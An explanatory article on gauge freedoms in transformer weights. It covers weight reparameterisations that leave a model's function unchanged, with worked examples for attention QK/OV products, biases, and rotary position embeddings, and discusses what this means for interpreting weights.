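# Gauge freedoms in transformer weights and the quantities that stay invariant

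## Why one transformer function has many sets of weights

A transformer is the neural network architecture used in current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Together they determine the function the network computes, meaning its output for every possible input.

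Many settings of a trained transformer's weights compute the same function. A gauge freedom is a continuous family of weight changes, often including large ones, that leave the output exactly the same on every input. Gauge freedoms matter to anyone who studies a model's weights to learn how it works, because some features of the weights reflect only an arbitrary choice among equivalent settings.

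### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, one output and two weights:

f(x) = abx

The network multiplies the input x by a to get a hidden value ax, then multiplies that by b. With weights (a, b) = (2, 3) it computes 6x, as it does with (6, 1), (1, 6) and (0.002, 3000). For any nonzero number c, the pairs (a, b) and (ca, b/c) give the same function, because c cancels in the product. Someone who can only feed in inputs and look at outputs can learn the product ab from a single trial with x = 1, but can't learn a from any number of trials.

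On a graph of b against a, the weights that compute 6x form the hyperbola ab = 6, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. A positive c moves the weights along their branch, and a negative c moves them to the other branch. *Flat oceans* (2026) writes the motion along a branch as the path (e^t a, e^−t b), which starts at (a, b) in the direction (a, −b). *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies training this network to multiply by a fixed positive number α. Every pair with product α minimises the loss, and the pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights.

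The changes (a, b) → (ca, b/c) form a group. A change by c followed by a change by c′ is a single change by cc′, a change by 1 does nothing, and a change by 1/c undoes a change by c. Van Nierop (2024) points out in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that the same reasoning applies to any network, since two changes that each leave the function unchanged also leave it unchanged when made one after the other. One change from a gauge freedom, such as c = 3, is called a gauge transformation. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings the transformations can reach from it, so the orbit of (2, 3) is the hyperbola.

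An invariant is a quantity, computed from the weights, that has the same value everywhere on an orbit. The product ab and its sign are invariant, but the weight a, the ratio a/b and the sum of squares a² + b² are not. A quantity is equivariant if it changes along the orbit by a fixed rule that depends on the transformation. The hidden value ax, for example, is multiplied by c. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) requires a sound claim about a network's internal representations to have an equivariant procedure and an invariant conclusion. In the two-weight network, one could record the hidden values for two inputs and conclude that one is twice the other. The recorded values depend on c, but their ratio does not.

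A canonical form is one representative of each orbit, chosen by a stated rule. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, picks the point where the two factors have equal size, which takes (2, 3) to (√6, √6). That point is unique as long as c is positive. If c can be negative, (−√6, −√6) is equally balanced, so the rule must also specify a sign. Setting a = 1 would also work and would give (1, 6) as the representative. Either rule lets two people compare their networks by first converting each one to its representative, but neither reveals a "true" value of a.

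Two settings on the same orbit always compute the same function, but settings on different orbits can also compute the same function. The pairs (5, 0) and (0, 5) both compute zero for every input, and no value of c turns one into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a symmetry group complete when it connects every pair of settings that compute the same function. Without completeness, a difference in an invariant shows that the known transformations do not connect two networks, but it does not prove that the networks behave differently.

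The freedom is much larger when matrices replace numbers. Let x be a row vector and let the network compute xAB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. For any invertible r by r matrix G, the pair (AG, G⁻¹B) computes the same thing, because AGG⁻¹B = AB. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, defines a gauge transformation of a matrix product this way. The single number c is now a matrix G with r² entries. All such matrices form the group GL(r), which contains O(r), the group of rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. The product AB is still invariant, but the individual entries of A, the lengths of its columns, and the angles between them can change.

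The word "gauge" comes from physics. In 1918, Hermann Weyl used it for a conventional choice of measuring scale at each point of space and time (*Gauge Theories in Physics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). That theory failed, but Weyl kept the name for changes to the electromagnetic potentials that alter nothing observable. Jackson and Okun (2001), in *Historical roots of gauge invariance*, date the English use of the word in this sense to 1929. The study of weights needs only the idea of a redundant description, although Van Nierop argues for a close correspondence between transformers and physical gauge theories.

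### One transformer block

A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which gives a row vector of width d. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every later layer takes as input and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding the output of another matrix.

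Most of the network is a stack of blocks. In the common pre-norm design, each block updates the stream x in two steps:

x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

The normalisation scales each token's vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. The usual versions are RMSNorm, which only rescales, and LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. The layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream.

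The attention step moves information between tokens. It has h parallel heads, each with four matrices. A head multiplies a token's normalised vector by W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vectors of that token and the earlier ones by W_K to get keys. Each score is the dot product of the query with a key, divided by √d_h, where d_h is the width of the head. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head uses these numbers to average the tokens' values, which it gets by multiplying their vectors by W_V. It then multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream.

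The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the normalised vector by W_up to get d_ff numbers, one per neuron, passes each through a non-linear activation function, and multiplies the result by W_down. Many recent models use a gated version with an extra matrix, W_gate. They apply the activation function to the output of W_gate instead, then multiply the result, neuron by neuron, by the output of W_up. After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

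| Matrix | Shape | Relation to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | vocabulary × d | writes |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (each head) | d × d_h | read |
| W_O (each head) | d_h × d | writes |
| W_up, and W_gate where present | d × d_ff | read |
| W_down | d_ff × d | writes |
| Unembedding W_U | d × vocabulary | reads |

The shapes are for row vectors and leave out biases. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they write W_Q W_K^T as W_Q^T W_K, and W_V W_O as W_O W_V.

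The two-weight example recurs throughout this block. Inside a head, there is no activation function between W_Q and W_K or between W_V and W_O, so each pair has a freedom much like that of A and B. The MLP has an activation function between its matrices, so it allows only the changes that can pass through that function. The stream is a shared set of coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate it without altering the model's behaviour if one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it.

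### Continuous or discrete, exact or approximate

Some changes to the weights preserve the function but do not belong to any continuous family. The standard example is swapping two neurons of an MLP. Swapping two columns of W_up and the matching rows of W_down leaves the sum over neurons unchanged. A layer with d_ff neurons has d_ff! orderings, and the heads of an attention layer can also be reordered. Generally, no continuous path between two orderings preserves the function, because a partial swap blends two neurons and changes what the layer computes.

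Placing a tanh between the weights of the two-weight network, so that f(x) = b·tanh(ax), reduces the continuous freedom to a discrete one. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of both weights leaves f unchanged. If both weights are non-zero, no other change to the weights does, so the hyperbola of equivalent weights shrinks to two points. Zhao and colleagues note that a continuous symmetry stretches a minimum of the training loss into a connected set, while a discrete symmetry creates separate copies of it.

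Usage varies on whether "gauge freedom" includes permutations. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) counts permutations of the heads as part of the gauge group of standard attention, and proves that this group is complete under conditions such as full column rank of the projection matrices. Reserving "gauge freedom" for the continuous families separates two kinds of freedom that need different tools, since calculus can detect a continuous freedom at a single weight setting but can't find a permutation.

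A gauge freedom is also exact. Algebraically, the output stays the same for every input, and on a computer it changes only by rounding error. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) applied random gauge transformations to a small network in double precision and found discrepancies of at most about 10⁻¹⁷. Discrepancies are larger in lower-precision number formats.

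Many other changes preserve the output only on certain data. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and every training example has x₁ = x₂. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ matters on those examples. Adding some amount to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ therefore preserves the output on the training data, but changes it on any input where x₁ ≠ x₂. Zhao and colleagues call this a data-dependent symmetry, and they distinguish it from changes that alter the function but keep the loss the same. In one of their examples, the loss depends only on dot products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs together doesn't change the loss.

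A gauge freedom must also leave the architecture unchanged. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes rescaling the residual stream by a different factor after each block. This preserves the function but requires a multiplier on the skip connection around each layer, which an ordinary pre-norm transformer doesn't have. The rescaled network has a different architecture, so the rescaling is not a gauge freedom of the original model's weights.

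### Reading a mechanism from the weights

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divides explanations of how a network works into activation-based and weight-based ones. Activation-based methods run the model on examples and record its activations, so their findings depend on the examples and they often need a large dataset. Weight-based methods identify mechanisms directly from the weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues gave an early demonstration on transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP. They multiplied matrices to obtain tables of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the present one together make a particular next token more likely.

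For example, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) computes one number, ρ, from each head's query and key matrices, without using any text. This number measures how strongly the head's scores can depend on the distance between tokens. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with a behavioural score for induction heads, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. Bento stresses that ρ measures capacity, so a head that can respond to position may not do so on a given input.

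Weights can also mislead about what matters in use. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a learned feature whose strongest direct connections were to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had nothing to do with its behaviour. Another feature upstream drove it, and that link was also very strong in the weights.

Arbitrary choices among equivalent weights are a separate hazard, and more data does not remove it. An analyst who finds the weights (0.002, 3000) in the two-weight network might report that the first layer shrinks the input almost to zero and the second scales it back up. An analyst who finds (2, 3) would not report this, even though both networks compute the same function. The first report describes only where that network's weights lie on the hyperbola.

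The same thing happens in real models. In the gradient study, Kim took an ELECTRA language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and rescaled the query and key matrices of its heads by factors that cancel, which left the predictions unchanged. Kim then ranked the heads in each version by the size of their gradients, a common measure of importance, and removed 22 from each. The two rankings disagreed about four of the 22. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is about as good as guessing. This was the widest gap in 14 such tests, so it doesn't show the typical effect, but it does show that the raw ranking can't be treated as a fact about what the model had learned.

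According to Yao and colleagues, a quantity computed from an internal representation belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model if a change that preserves the function can alter it. Whether it follows that only invariants can explain a network is more contested. Either way, before interpreting a large weight, a small angle or a ranking of heads, researchers need to know which transformations the architecture allows and whether they could have produced it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) found that even cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two internal vectors point the same way, can change substantially while the predictions stay fixed.

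Single weights are the hardest case, because a general invertible matrix mixes each one with many others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) interprets them individually, but in models trained to keep most weights at zero. This constraint removes much of the freedom to mix weights, since most invertible matrices would turn the zeros into nonzero values. Rescaling is still possible because it keeps zeros at zero, so the size of a nonzero weight can still be arbitrary. Ordinary dense models have no pattern of zeros to single out one set of coordinates.

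## Attention heads: what the query-key and value-output products leave free

A head uses its four matrices only in two pairs. If x_i and x_j are the normalised vectors of tokens i and j, the score of i's query against j's key is

score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^T / √d_h = x_i (W_Q W_K^T) x_j^T / √d_h

The query and key matrices affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_K^T, a d by d matrix known as the query-key or QK matrix. With a_ij for the attention weights that come out of the softmax, the head adds this vector to the stream of token i:

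Σ_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O)

The value and output matrices affect the head's output only through their product W_V W_O, called the value-output or OV matrix. The QK matrix sets where the head attends, and the OV matrix sets what it copies from there.

Each product has the freedom of any matrix product. For the QK matrix, take any invertible d_h by d_h matrix A and make the change

W_Q → W_Q A, W_K → W_K A^−T

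where A^−T is the transpose of A⁻¹. The new QK matrix is W_Q A A⁻¹ W_K^T, which equals the old one. In the same way, any invertible d_h by d_h matrix B gives the change

W_V → W_V B, W_O → B⁻¹ W_O

which preserves the OV matrix. A and B are independent of each other, and each head can have its own pair. This derivation assumes that nothing stands between W_Q and W_K, which is no longer true with rotary position encoding.

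Elhage and colleagues expressed an attention head entirely in terms of the two products, without queries or keys. They classed queries, keys and values as vectors with no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out their individual coordinates. McCormick (2025) quotes their description of these vectors as "intermediate results" and says that the merged QK matrix gives a "pattern" for selecting tokens, while the merged OV matrix gives the "message" that a token passes on if selected.

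Some measurements use only the products, so the choice of factors doesn't affect them. Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. They combined each OV matrix with the embedding and unembedding matrices and checked whether the eigenvalues of the result were mostly positive. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, and that count is the same for every choice of B.

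Models store the factors because the product takes more space and computation. With d = 768 and d_h = 64, W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 entries, while their product has 589,824.

### A worked example

Let d and d_h both be 2, and let A = [3 5; 1 2], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its inverse is [2 −5; −1 3], so A^−T = [2 −1; −5 3].

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | [1 0; 0 1] | [3 5; 1 2] |
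| W_K | [2 0; 0 1] | [4 −2; −5 3] |
| W_Q W_K^T | [2 0; 0 1] | [2 0; 0 1] |

Before the change, an analyst might describe the head as having two separate channels, because the first coordinate of the query depends only on the first coordinate of the stream and the two columns of W_Q are perpendicular. After the change, every entry of both matrices is nonzero, some key weights are negative, and the columns of W_Q are about 3 degrees apart.

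The head still gives each pair of tokens the same score as before. Suppose the attending token has the vector (1, 1) and the other token has (1, 2). The original matrices give the query (1, 1) and the key (2, 2), whose dot product is 4. The new matrices give the query (4, 7) and the key (−6, 4), whose dot product is −24 + 28 = 4.

### Why nothing else is free in one product

A general invertible matrix is the only freedom in a product of full-rank factors. Suppose W_Q, W_K, W_Q′ and W_K′ are d by d_h matrices of rank d_h, and that both pairs have the same product:

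W_Q W_K^T = W_Q′ W_K′^T

Because the columns of W_K′ are linearly independent, the d_h by d_h matrix W_K′^T W_K′ has an inverse. Multiplying both sides on the right by W_K′(W_K′^T W_K′)⁻¹ leaves W_Q′ alone on the right-hand side, so

W_Q′ = W_Q A, with A = W_K^T W_K′ (W_K′^T W_K′)⁻¹

A is invertible, since otherwise W_Q A would have rank below d_h. Substituting W_Q A for W_Q′ in the original equation gives W_Q W_K^T = W_Q A W_K′^T. The columns of W_Q are independent, so W_Q cancels from the left, leaving W_K^T = A W_K′^T. Therefore W_K′ = W_K A^−T, the change described above.

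Only one matrix A works. If W_Q A = W_Q C, then W_Q(A − C) = 0, so A = C because the columns of W_Q are linearly independent. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes this uniqueness as the symmetry group acting freely on generic weights. The same proof works for W_V and W_O.

Given two heads with the same QK matrix, an analyst can use the formula for A to compute the transformation that connects them. For the matrices in the table, the result is [3 5; 1 2].

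Each product leaves a fixed number of directions in its weights undetermined. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts d_h² such directions among the 2·d·d_h entries of a query-key pair. The undetermined share is half when d_h = d, as in the example, and shrinks as heads get narrower.

### The theorem for a whole layer

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Many implementations instead concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because cutting the large matrix into blocks gives each head its own W_O.

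In principle, a sum could hide further freedoms, since a change in one head might compensate for a change in another. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that this does not happen under mild conditions. They consider two layers with h heads each that give the same output on every sequence of every length. The conditions are:

- the head width d_h is at most d, and every QK and OV matrix has rank d_h;
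- within each layer, no two heads have the same QK matrix.

Then one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering its heads and applying one A and one B to each head. The layer's continuous freedom is therefore exactly GL(d_h) × GL(d_h) for each head, and its only discrete freedom is the order of the heads.

In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem without assuming that the two layers have the same number of heads, since this follows from the other conditions. They also show that the theorem still holds when sinusoidal position vectors are added to the input, as in the original transformer. These vectors only shift the input, and an attention layer already accepts every possible input, including the shifted ones.

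Wang and Wang derive the same group differently. They first find all the infinitesimal weight changes that preserve the function and show that these come only from the matrices A and B. They then show that equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads. Besides full column rank, they require a property of the heads they call "head-wise attention controllability".

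These results assume that an attention layer can receive any vectors as input. Inside a language model, a layer receives only the vectors that earlier layers and the normalisation produce, so two layers could differ as functions and still give the same outputs for every input they receive in the model.

### Why heads cannot compensate for one another

The central step is to show that heads with different QK matrices are linearly independent functions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, give a short argument that uses the output at the last token of a sequence with one token of vector q + u followed by m tokens of vector q.

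Write M for a head's QK matrix and N for its OV matrix. All the copies of q get the same score, and the odd token's score exceeds it by s = q M u^T / √d_h. With r = e^s, the softmax gives the odd token the weight r/(m + r). The head's output is

qN + (r / (m + r)) uN

The layer's output is the sum of such terms, one for each head. It is a ratio of polynomials in m, so its values at m = 1, 2, 3, ... determine it for every real m, including negative numbers. As m approaches −r for a given head, that head's term grows without limit unless uN is zero. Heads with a different r stay finite there, so they cannot cancel it. For almost every choice of q and u, heads with different QK matrices have different values of r.

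Subtracting one attention layer from another gives a larger attention layer that contains the heads of both, with the signs of the subtracted layer's OV matrices flipped. If the two layers compute the same function, the larger layer always outputs zero, so the OV matrices of heads that share a QK matrix must sum to zero. If the QK matrices within each original layer are distinct and no OV matrix is zero, each group of heads sharing a QK matrix has exactly one head from each layer, and the two heads have equal OV matrices. The proof for a single product then gives A and B for each pair.

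Tran and colleagues prove independence with a similar sequence, one token followed by repeats of another, but they use the output at the first token. Kim and Kim use only the output at the last token, so their proof also covers language models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

Whether a layer's outputs determine its QK matrices depends on the length of the inputs. Take two heads with opposite QK matrices, M and −M, and the same OV matrix N. On a two-token input x, y, if the first head gives y the weight p, the second gives it 1 − p. Their combined output is (x + y)N whatever M is, so M cannot be determined from two-token inputs. Tran and colleagues note that such opposite scores can make the proof fail when the sequence length is fixed. Kim and Kim prove that outputs on three-token inputs are enough to determine a layer's QK matrices and the part of each OV matrix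 that affects the observed output.

Kim and Kim also give a procedure for recovering these quantities without access to the weights. The experimenter chooses arbitrary input vectors and observes one number, a fixed linear readout of the last token's output. If the h heads have distinct QK matrices and each contributes to the readout, the procedure recovers every QK matrix and each OV matrix's effect on the readout from 4hd² − 2h + 1 inputs of at most 2h + 1 tokens. It assumes exact arithmetic and cannot recover the order of the heads or the separate factors W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.

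### What happens when a condition fails

The conditions of the theorem hold for almost all weights, and *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) allows for such exceptions in its definition of a maximal symmetry group. The group must connect all equivalent weight settings outside a small set defined by finitely many polynomial equations. In the two-weight network, this set is ab = 0, which splits into three orbits.

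For matrices, this exception arises when one loses rank. If the last column of W_K is zero, the last coordinate of every key is zero, so the last column of W_Q can take any value without affecting a score. Most of these values are not reachable by any A, because the columns of W_Q A are always combinations of the columns of W_Q. If W_O is zero, as after pruning a head, the head adds nothing and its other matrices can take any values.

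Equal QK matrices cause a more interesting failure. Two heads with the same QK matrix always have the same attention weights, so their combined output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices, N₁ + N₂. One head can hand part of its OV matrix to the other. For example, let d = 2 and d_h = 1, and compare two versions of such a pair:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| N₁ | [1 0; 0 0] | [½ ½; ½ ½] |
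| N₂ | [0 0; 0 1] | [½ −½; −½ ½] |
| N₁ + N₂ | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |

In the first version, each head copies one coordinate of the stream. In the second, one head writes the average of the two coordinates into both, and the other writes half their difference into both with opposite signs. The layer computes the same function in both versions, although both heads' OV matrices are different.

We can count this extra freedom by writing the two heads as one. Placing their W_V matrices side by side and stacking their W_O matrices gives a single product with inner width 2d_h. Any invertible 2d_h by 2d_h matrix can be inserted between these larger factors, together with its inverse, without changing the product. If the combined factors have full rank, the value side of the pair therefore has 4d_h² free directions, compared with 2d_h² for two heads with different QK matrices.

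Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, call a set of heads that share a QK matrix a head cluster. Only the sum of the cluster's OV matrices is identifiable. If that sum is zero, the cluster is "dead", and its shared QK matrix is arbitrary too. Kim and Kim obtain a canonical form for the layer by merging each cluster into one head and discarding the dead clusters. A merged head may need an OV matrix of rank greater than d_h, so the canonical form does not always fit the original architecture.

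Random initialisation gives exactly equal QK matrices with probability zero, but nearly equal ones can still make two heads hard to distinguish. If two heads' QK matrices differ by a small amount ε, subtracting a fixed matrix from one head's OV matrix and adding it to the other's changes the output by order ε. This is not a gauge freedom, because the function changes, but an analyst who assigns separate roles to the two heads is relying on a distinction that barely affects the output. Kim and Kim give a two-head example showing that distinct QK matrices and nonzero contributions do not by themselves limit how much a small output error can distort the recovered weights.

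### Biases

Some models add a learned bias vector to each query, key and value, and another to the layer's output. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score multiplied by √d_h has four terms:

x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + b_Q W_K^T x_j^T + x_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T

The key bias appears only in the last two terms, neither of which depends on the attended token j, so it adds the same number to every score in the row for token i. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, because adding c to every score multiplies each exponential and the sum in the denominator by e^c. For instance, the scores 0.1 and 0.2 give the same weights as 5.1 and 5.2. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) describes attention as "fully determined by differences in scores". The key bias can therefore take any value, which gives each head another d_h free directions.

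The query bias affects attention through the second term, which depends on the attended token but not on the attending one, so it favors the same tokens for every query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a learned score of this kind and interprets it as a positive gate on each token. When A changes the factors, b_Q must change to b_Q A. The vector b_Q W_K^T then stays the same, so it is the invariant that describes the query bias's effect.

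The value bias is redundant for a different reason. The attention weights of a token sum to one, so averaging the values gives back b_V in full, wherever the head attends:

Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V + b_V

Multiplication by W_O turns the value bias b_V into a constant vector b_V W_O, which one can add to the layer's output bias b_O while setting b_V to zero. More generally, adding any vector c to a head's value bias and subtracting c W_O from b_O preserves the function. The invariant is the total b_O + Σ b_V W_O, where the sum runs over heads.

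Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the query, key and value biases in trained RoBERTa and BART language models. They replaced each kind of bias throughout a model with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran 100 sentences through it. New key biases changed the final hidden states by at most about 10⁻⁴, a difference they attribute to rounding error. New query or value biases changed some entries by amounts from about 1 to as much as 100.

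Accuracy followed the same pattern. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a RoBERTa model scored 96.44% both before and after Namazifar and colleagues randomised its key biases. Randomising the query biases reduced accuracy to 70.07%, and randomising the value biases reduced it to 49.08%. They conclude that the value bias has an important role. This is compatible with the value bias being redundant, because they changed b_V without adjusting the output bias, and so changed the invariant total.

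The redundancy is also useful in training. BitFit adapts a model to a new task by training only its biases. For BitFit on BART-large, freezing the key biases reduced the number of trainable parameters by 11.1%, with no statistically significant change in summary quality.

Both cancellations depend on the standard softmax. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes two models, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, that add a learned scalar for each head to the softmax denominator. This extra term stays fixed when all the scores shift, so the shift now changes the attention weights. The weights over tokens also sum to less than one, by an amount that varies with the input, so the value bias no longer contributes a constant. Neither bias is redundant in such a model, but the changes by A and B still preserve the function because they leave every score and every OV matrix unchanged.

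## Rotary positions and shared keys: how they shrink the freedom

An arbitrary invertible matrix A cancels between W_Q and W_K only if the two are multiplied directly, but most current language models apply a rotation between them. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) divides the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs and rotates each pair, or plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes the usual schedule, in which the first plane turns by 1 radian per token and each later plane turns more slowly. With the common base of 10,000, the last plane turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

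Let R_m be the d_h by d_h matrix that rotates every plane by its angle for position m. Apart from the factor 1/√d_h, the score of the token at position m against the token at position n is

(x_m W_Q R_m)(x_n W_K R_n)^T = x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_K^T x_n^T

The two rotations combine into a single rotation R_t, which depends only on the relative position t = m − n. Changing the factors by A replaces R_t with A R_t A⁻¹. When W_Q and W_K have full rank, the score therefore stays the same only if A R_t = R_t A for every t.

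Sinusoidal encodings, by contrast, only shift the layer's input, so the full freedom survives.

### Which matrices commute with the rotations

For row vectors, the block of R_t for plane k is [cos tθ_k, sin tθ_k; −sin tθ_k, cos tθ_k], where θ_k is the plane's angle per token. Suppose A commutes with R_1. Then it also commutes with the inverse R_−1, and with the sum R_1 + R_−1. The sines cancel in this sum, which leaves a diagonal matrix with the entry 2 cos θ_k at both coordinates of plane k. Let A_jk be the 2 by 2 block of A in the rows of plane j and the columns of plane k. Commuting with the diagonal matrix requires

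(cos θ_j − cos θ_k) A_jk = 0

The angles are all different and lie between 0 and π, so their cosines differ. Every block with j ≠ k must be zero, so A cannot mix planes.

Each remaining block must commute with its own plane's rotation, cos θ_k I + sin θ_k J, where J = [0 1; −1 0]. Since sin θ_k is not zero, the block must commute with J, and multiplying out both orders shows that it has the form [a b; −b a]. If we write the plane's coordinates (z₁, z₂) as the complex number z₁ + i z₂, the block multiplies it by a + bi, which rotates and scales the plane. In each plane, R_t also multiplies by a complex number. Complex multiplication is commutative, so any nonzero a + bi in each plane works for every t.

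Rotary positions reduce a head's query-key freedom from d_h² dimensions to d_h, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head of width 128. The value-output freedom keeps all d_h² dimensions because, as Kim notes, it acts after the head has computed its attention weights. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, consider only rotations, find one free angle per plane, and judge these angles too few to be useful for reducing activation outliers.

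### The theorem for a whole layer

Tran and colleagues proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that a rotary attention layer has no other freedom under mild conditions. They take two layers that give the same output on every sequence, and require that:

- all four matrices of every head have rank d_h, which is smaller than d;
- the rotation angles are distinct and lie between 0 and π;
- within each layer, no two heads have the same matrix W_Q R_t W_K^T at every t;
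- no head has a W_Q W_K^T whose symmetric part is zero.

The layers then have the same number of heads, and one can turn the first layer into the second by reordering its heads and applying one rotary A and one general B to each. The condition on distinct heads is weaker than in the theorem without RoPE, since two heads may share W_Q W_K^T if they differ at some other relative position. Wang and Wang obtain the same group for models such as LLaMA and Qwen, again with exceptions for special weight settings.

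A layer with RoPE has the same number of weights as one without it, but fewer of them are redundant, so the class of functions it can represent has a higher dimension. Tran and colleagues conclude that this class is strictly larger, and offer this as a reason for RoPE's popularity. However, it does not contain the class that layers without RoPE represent, because a head that rotates every plane cannot produce scores that ignore position unless all its scores are zero. The higher dimension also doesn't show that the additional functions are useful.

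### One complex matrix per plane

With RoPE, the family of matrices W_Q R_t W_K^T, one for each relative position t, replaces the single QK matrix as the invariant. One complex matrix per rotation plane describes this family more compactly.

Each plane has two columns in W_Q. Let u_k be the complex vector with the first column as its real part and the second as its imaginary part, and let v_k be the same for W_K. Define the d by d matrix C_k = u_k v_k^†, where † means transposing and taking complex conjugates. C_k has rank one, and multiplying out the rotation gives

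W_Q R_t W_K^T = Σ_k Re(e^(itθ_k) C_k)

*GaugeRoPE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the score in an equivalent complex form. The matrices C_k determine the family by this formula, and the family also determines the matrices, because the functions cos tθ_k and sin tθ_k are linearly independent. Any d_h consecutive values of t are enough to solve for the real and imaginary parts of the C_k. These values can all be positive, as in a language model where tokens attend only to earlier tokens and themselves.

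This also shows why a single head has no further freedom. Two nonzero rank-one matrices u v^† and u′ v′^† are equal only if u′ = cu and v′ = v/c̄ for some nonzero complex number c with conjugate c̄. One block of A makes exactly this change, with c = a + bi.

The table shows two changes to a head with a single plane. The starting matrices and the second change, A = [3 5; 1 2], come from the earlier worked example without RoPE.

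| | Original | Changed by c = 1 + i | Changed by A = [3 5; 1 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 1; −1 1] | [3 5; 1 2] |
| W_K | [2 0; 0 1] | [1 1; −½ ½] | [4 −2; −5 3] |
| W_Q W_K^T | [2 0; 0 1] | [2 0; 0 1] | [2 0; 0 1] |
| C | [2 −i; 2i 1] | [2 −i; 2i 1] | [2+26i −34i; 10i 1−13i] |
| W_Q R_t W_K^T at a quarter turn | [0 1; −2 0] | [0 1; −2 0] | [−26 34; −10 13] |

All three versions have the same W_Q W_K^T, which is the real part of C. For an attending token (1, 1) and an attended token (1, 2), each gives a score of 4 without rotation. At a quarter turn, the first two versions give 0 and the third gives 58, so the third version computes a different function.

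### What W_Q W_K^T leaves out

In a RoPE model, W_Q W_K^T is still invariant, but it determines the attention score only at relative position t = 0. At that position a token attends to itself, so the same vector appears on both sides of the matrix and only the matrix's symmetric part affects the score. W_Q W_K^T therefore doesn't measure how strongly one token attends to a different one, because two different tokens never share a position.

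W_Q W_K^T can still be a good approximation for planes that have barely turned. In a head of width 128 with the usual schedule, the slowest plane takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn. The fastest takes just over six, so its contribution reverses sign within about three tokens. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed distance back. Of their 64 planes, the 42 fastest, for which W_Q W_K^T is least accurate, contributed more to this behaviour than the 22 slowest.

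The smaller group also makes some new quantities invariant. One is the size of C_k, the length of u_k times the length of v_k, which measures how strongly a head can use plane k. Without RoPE, a general A could move this strength to other planes. The two lengths are not invariant separately. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) found that the sizes of query and key weights follow matching profiles when grouped by rotary frequency. Scaling a plane up in W_Q and down in W_K would destroy the match without changing the function, so the match is a property of the particular weights that training produced. Yao and colleagues point out that angles between queries also remain arbitrary, because each plane can have a different scale.

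With RoPE, the key bias is also no longer redundant. If the model adds b_K before rotating the keys, the bias contributes x_m W_Q R_(m−n) b_K^T to the score. This term depends on the position of the attended token, so it doesn't cancel in the softmax.

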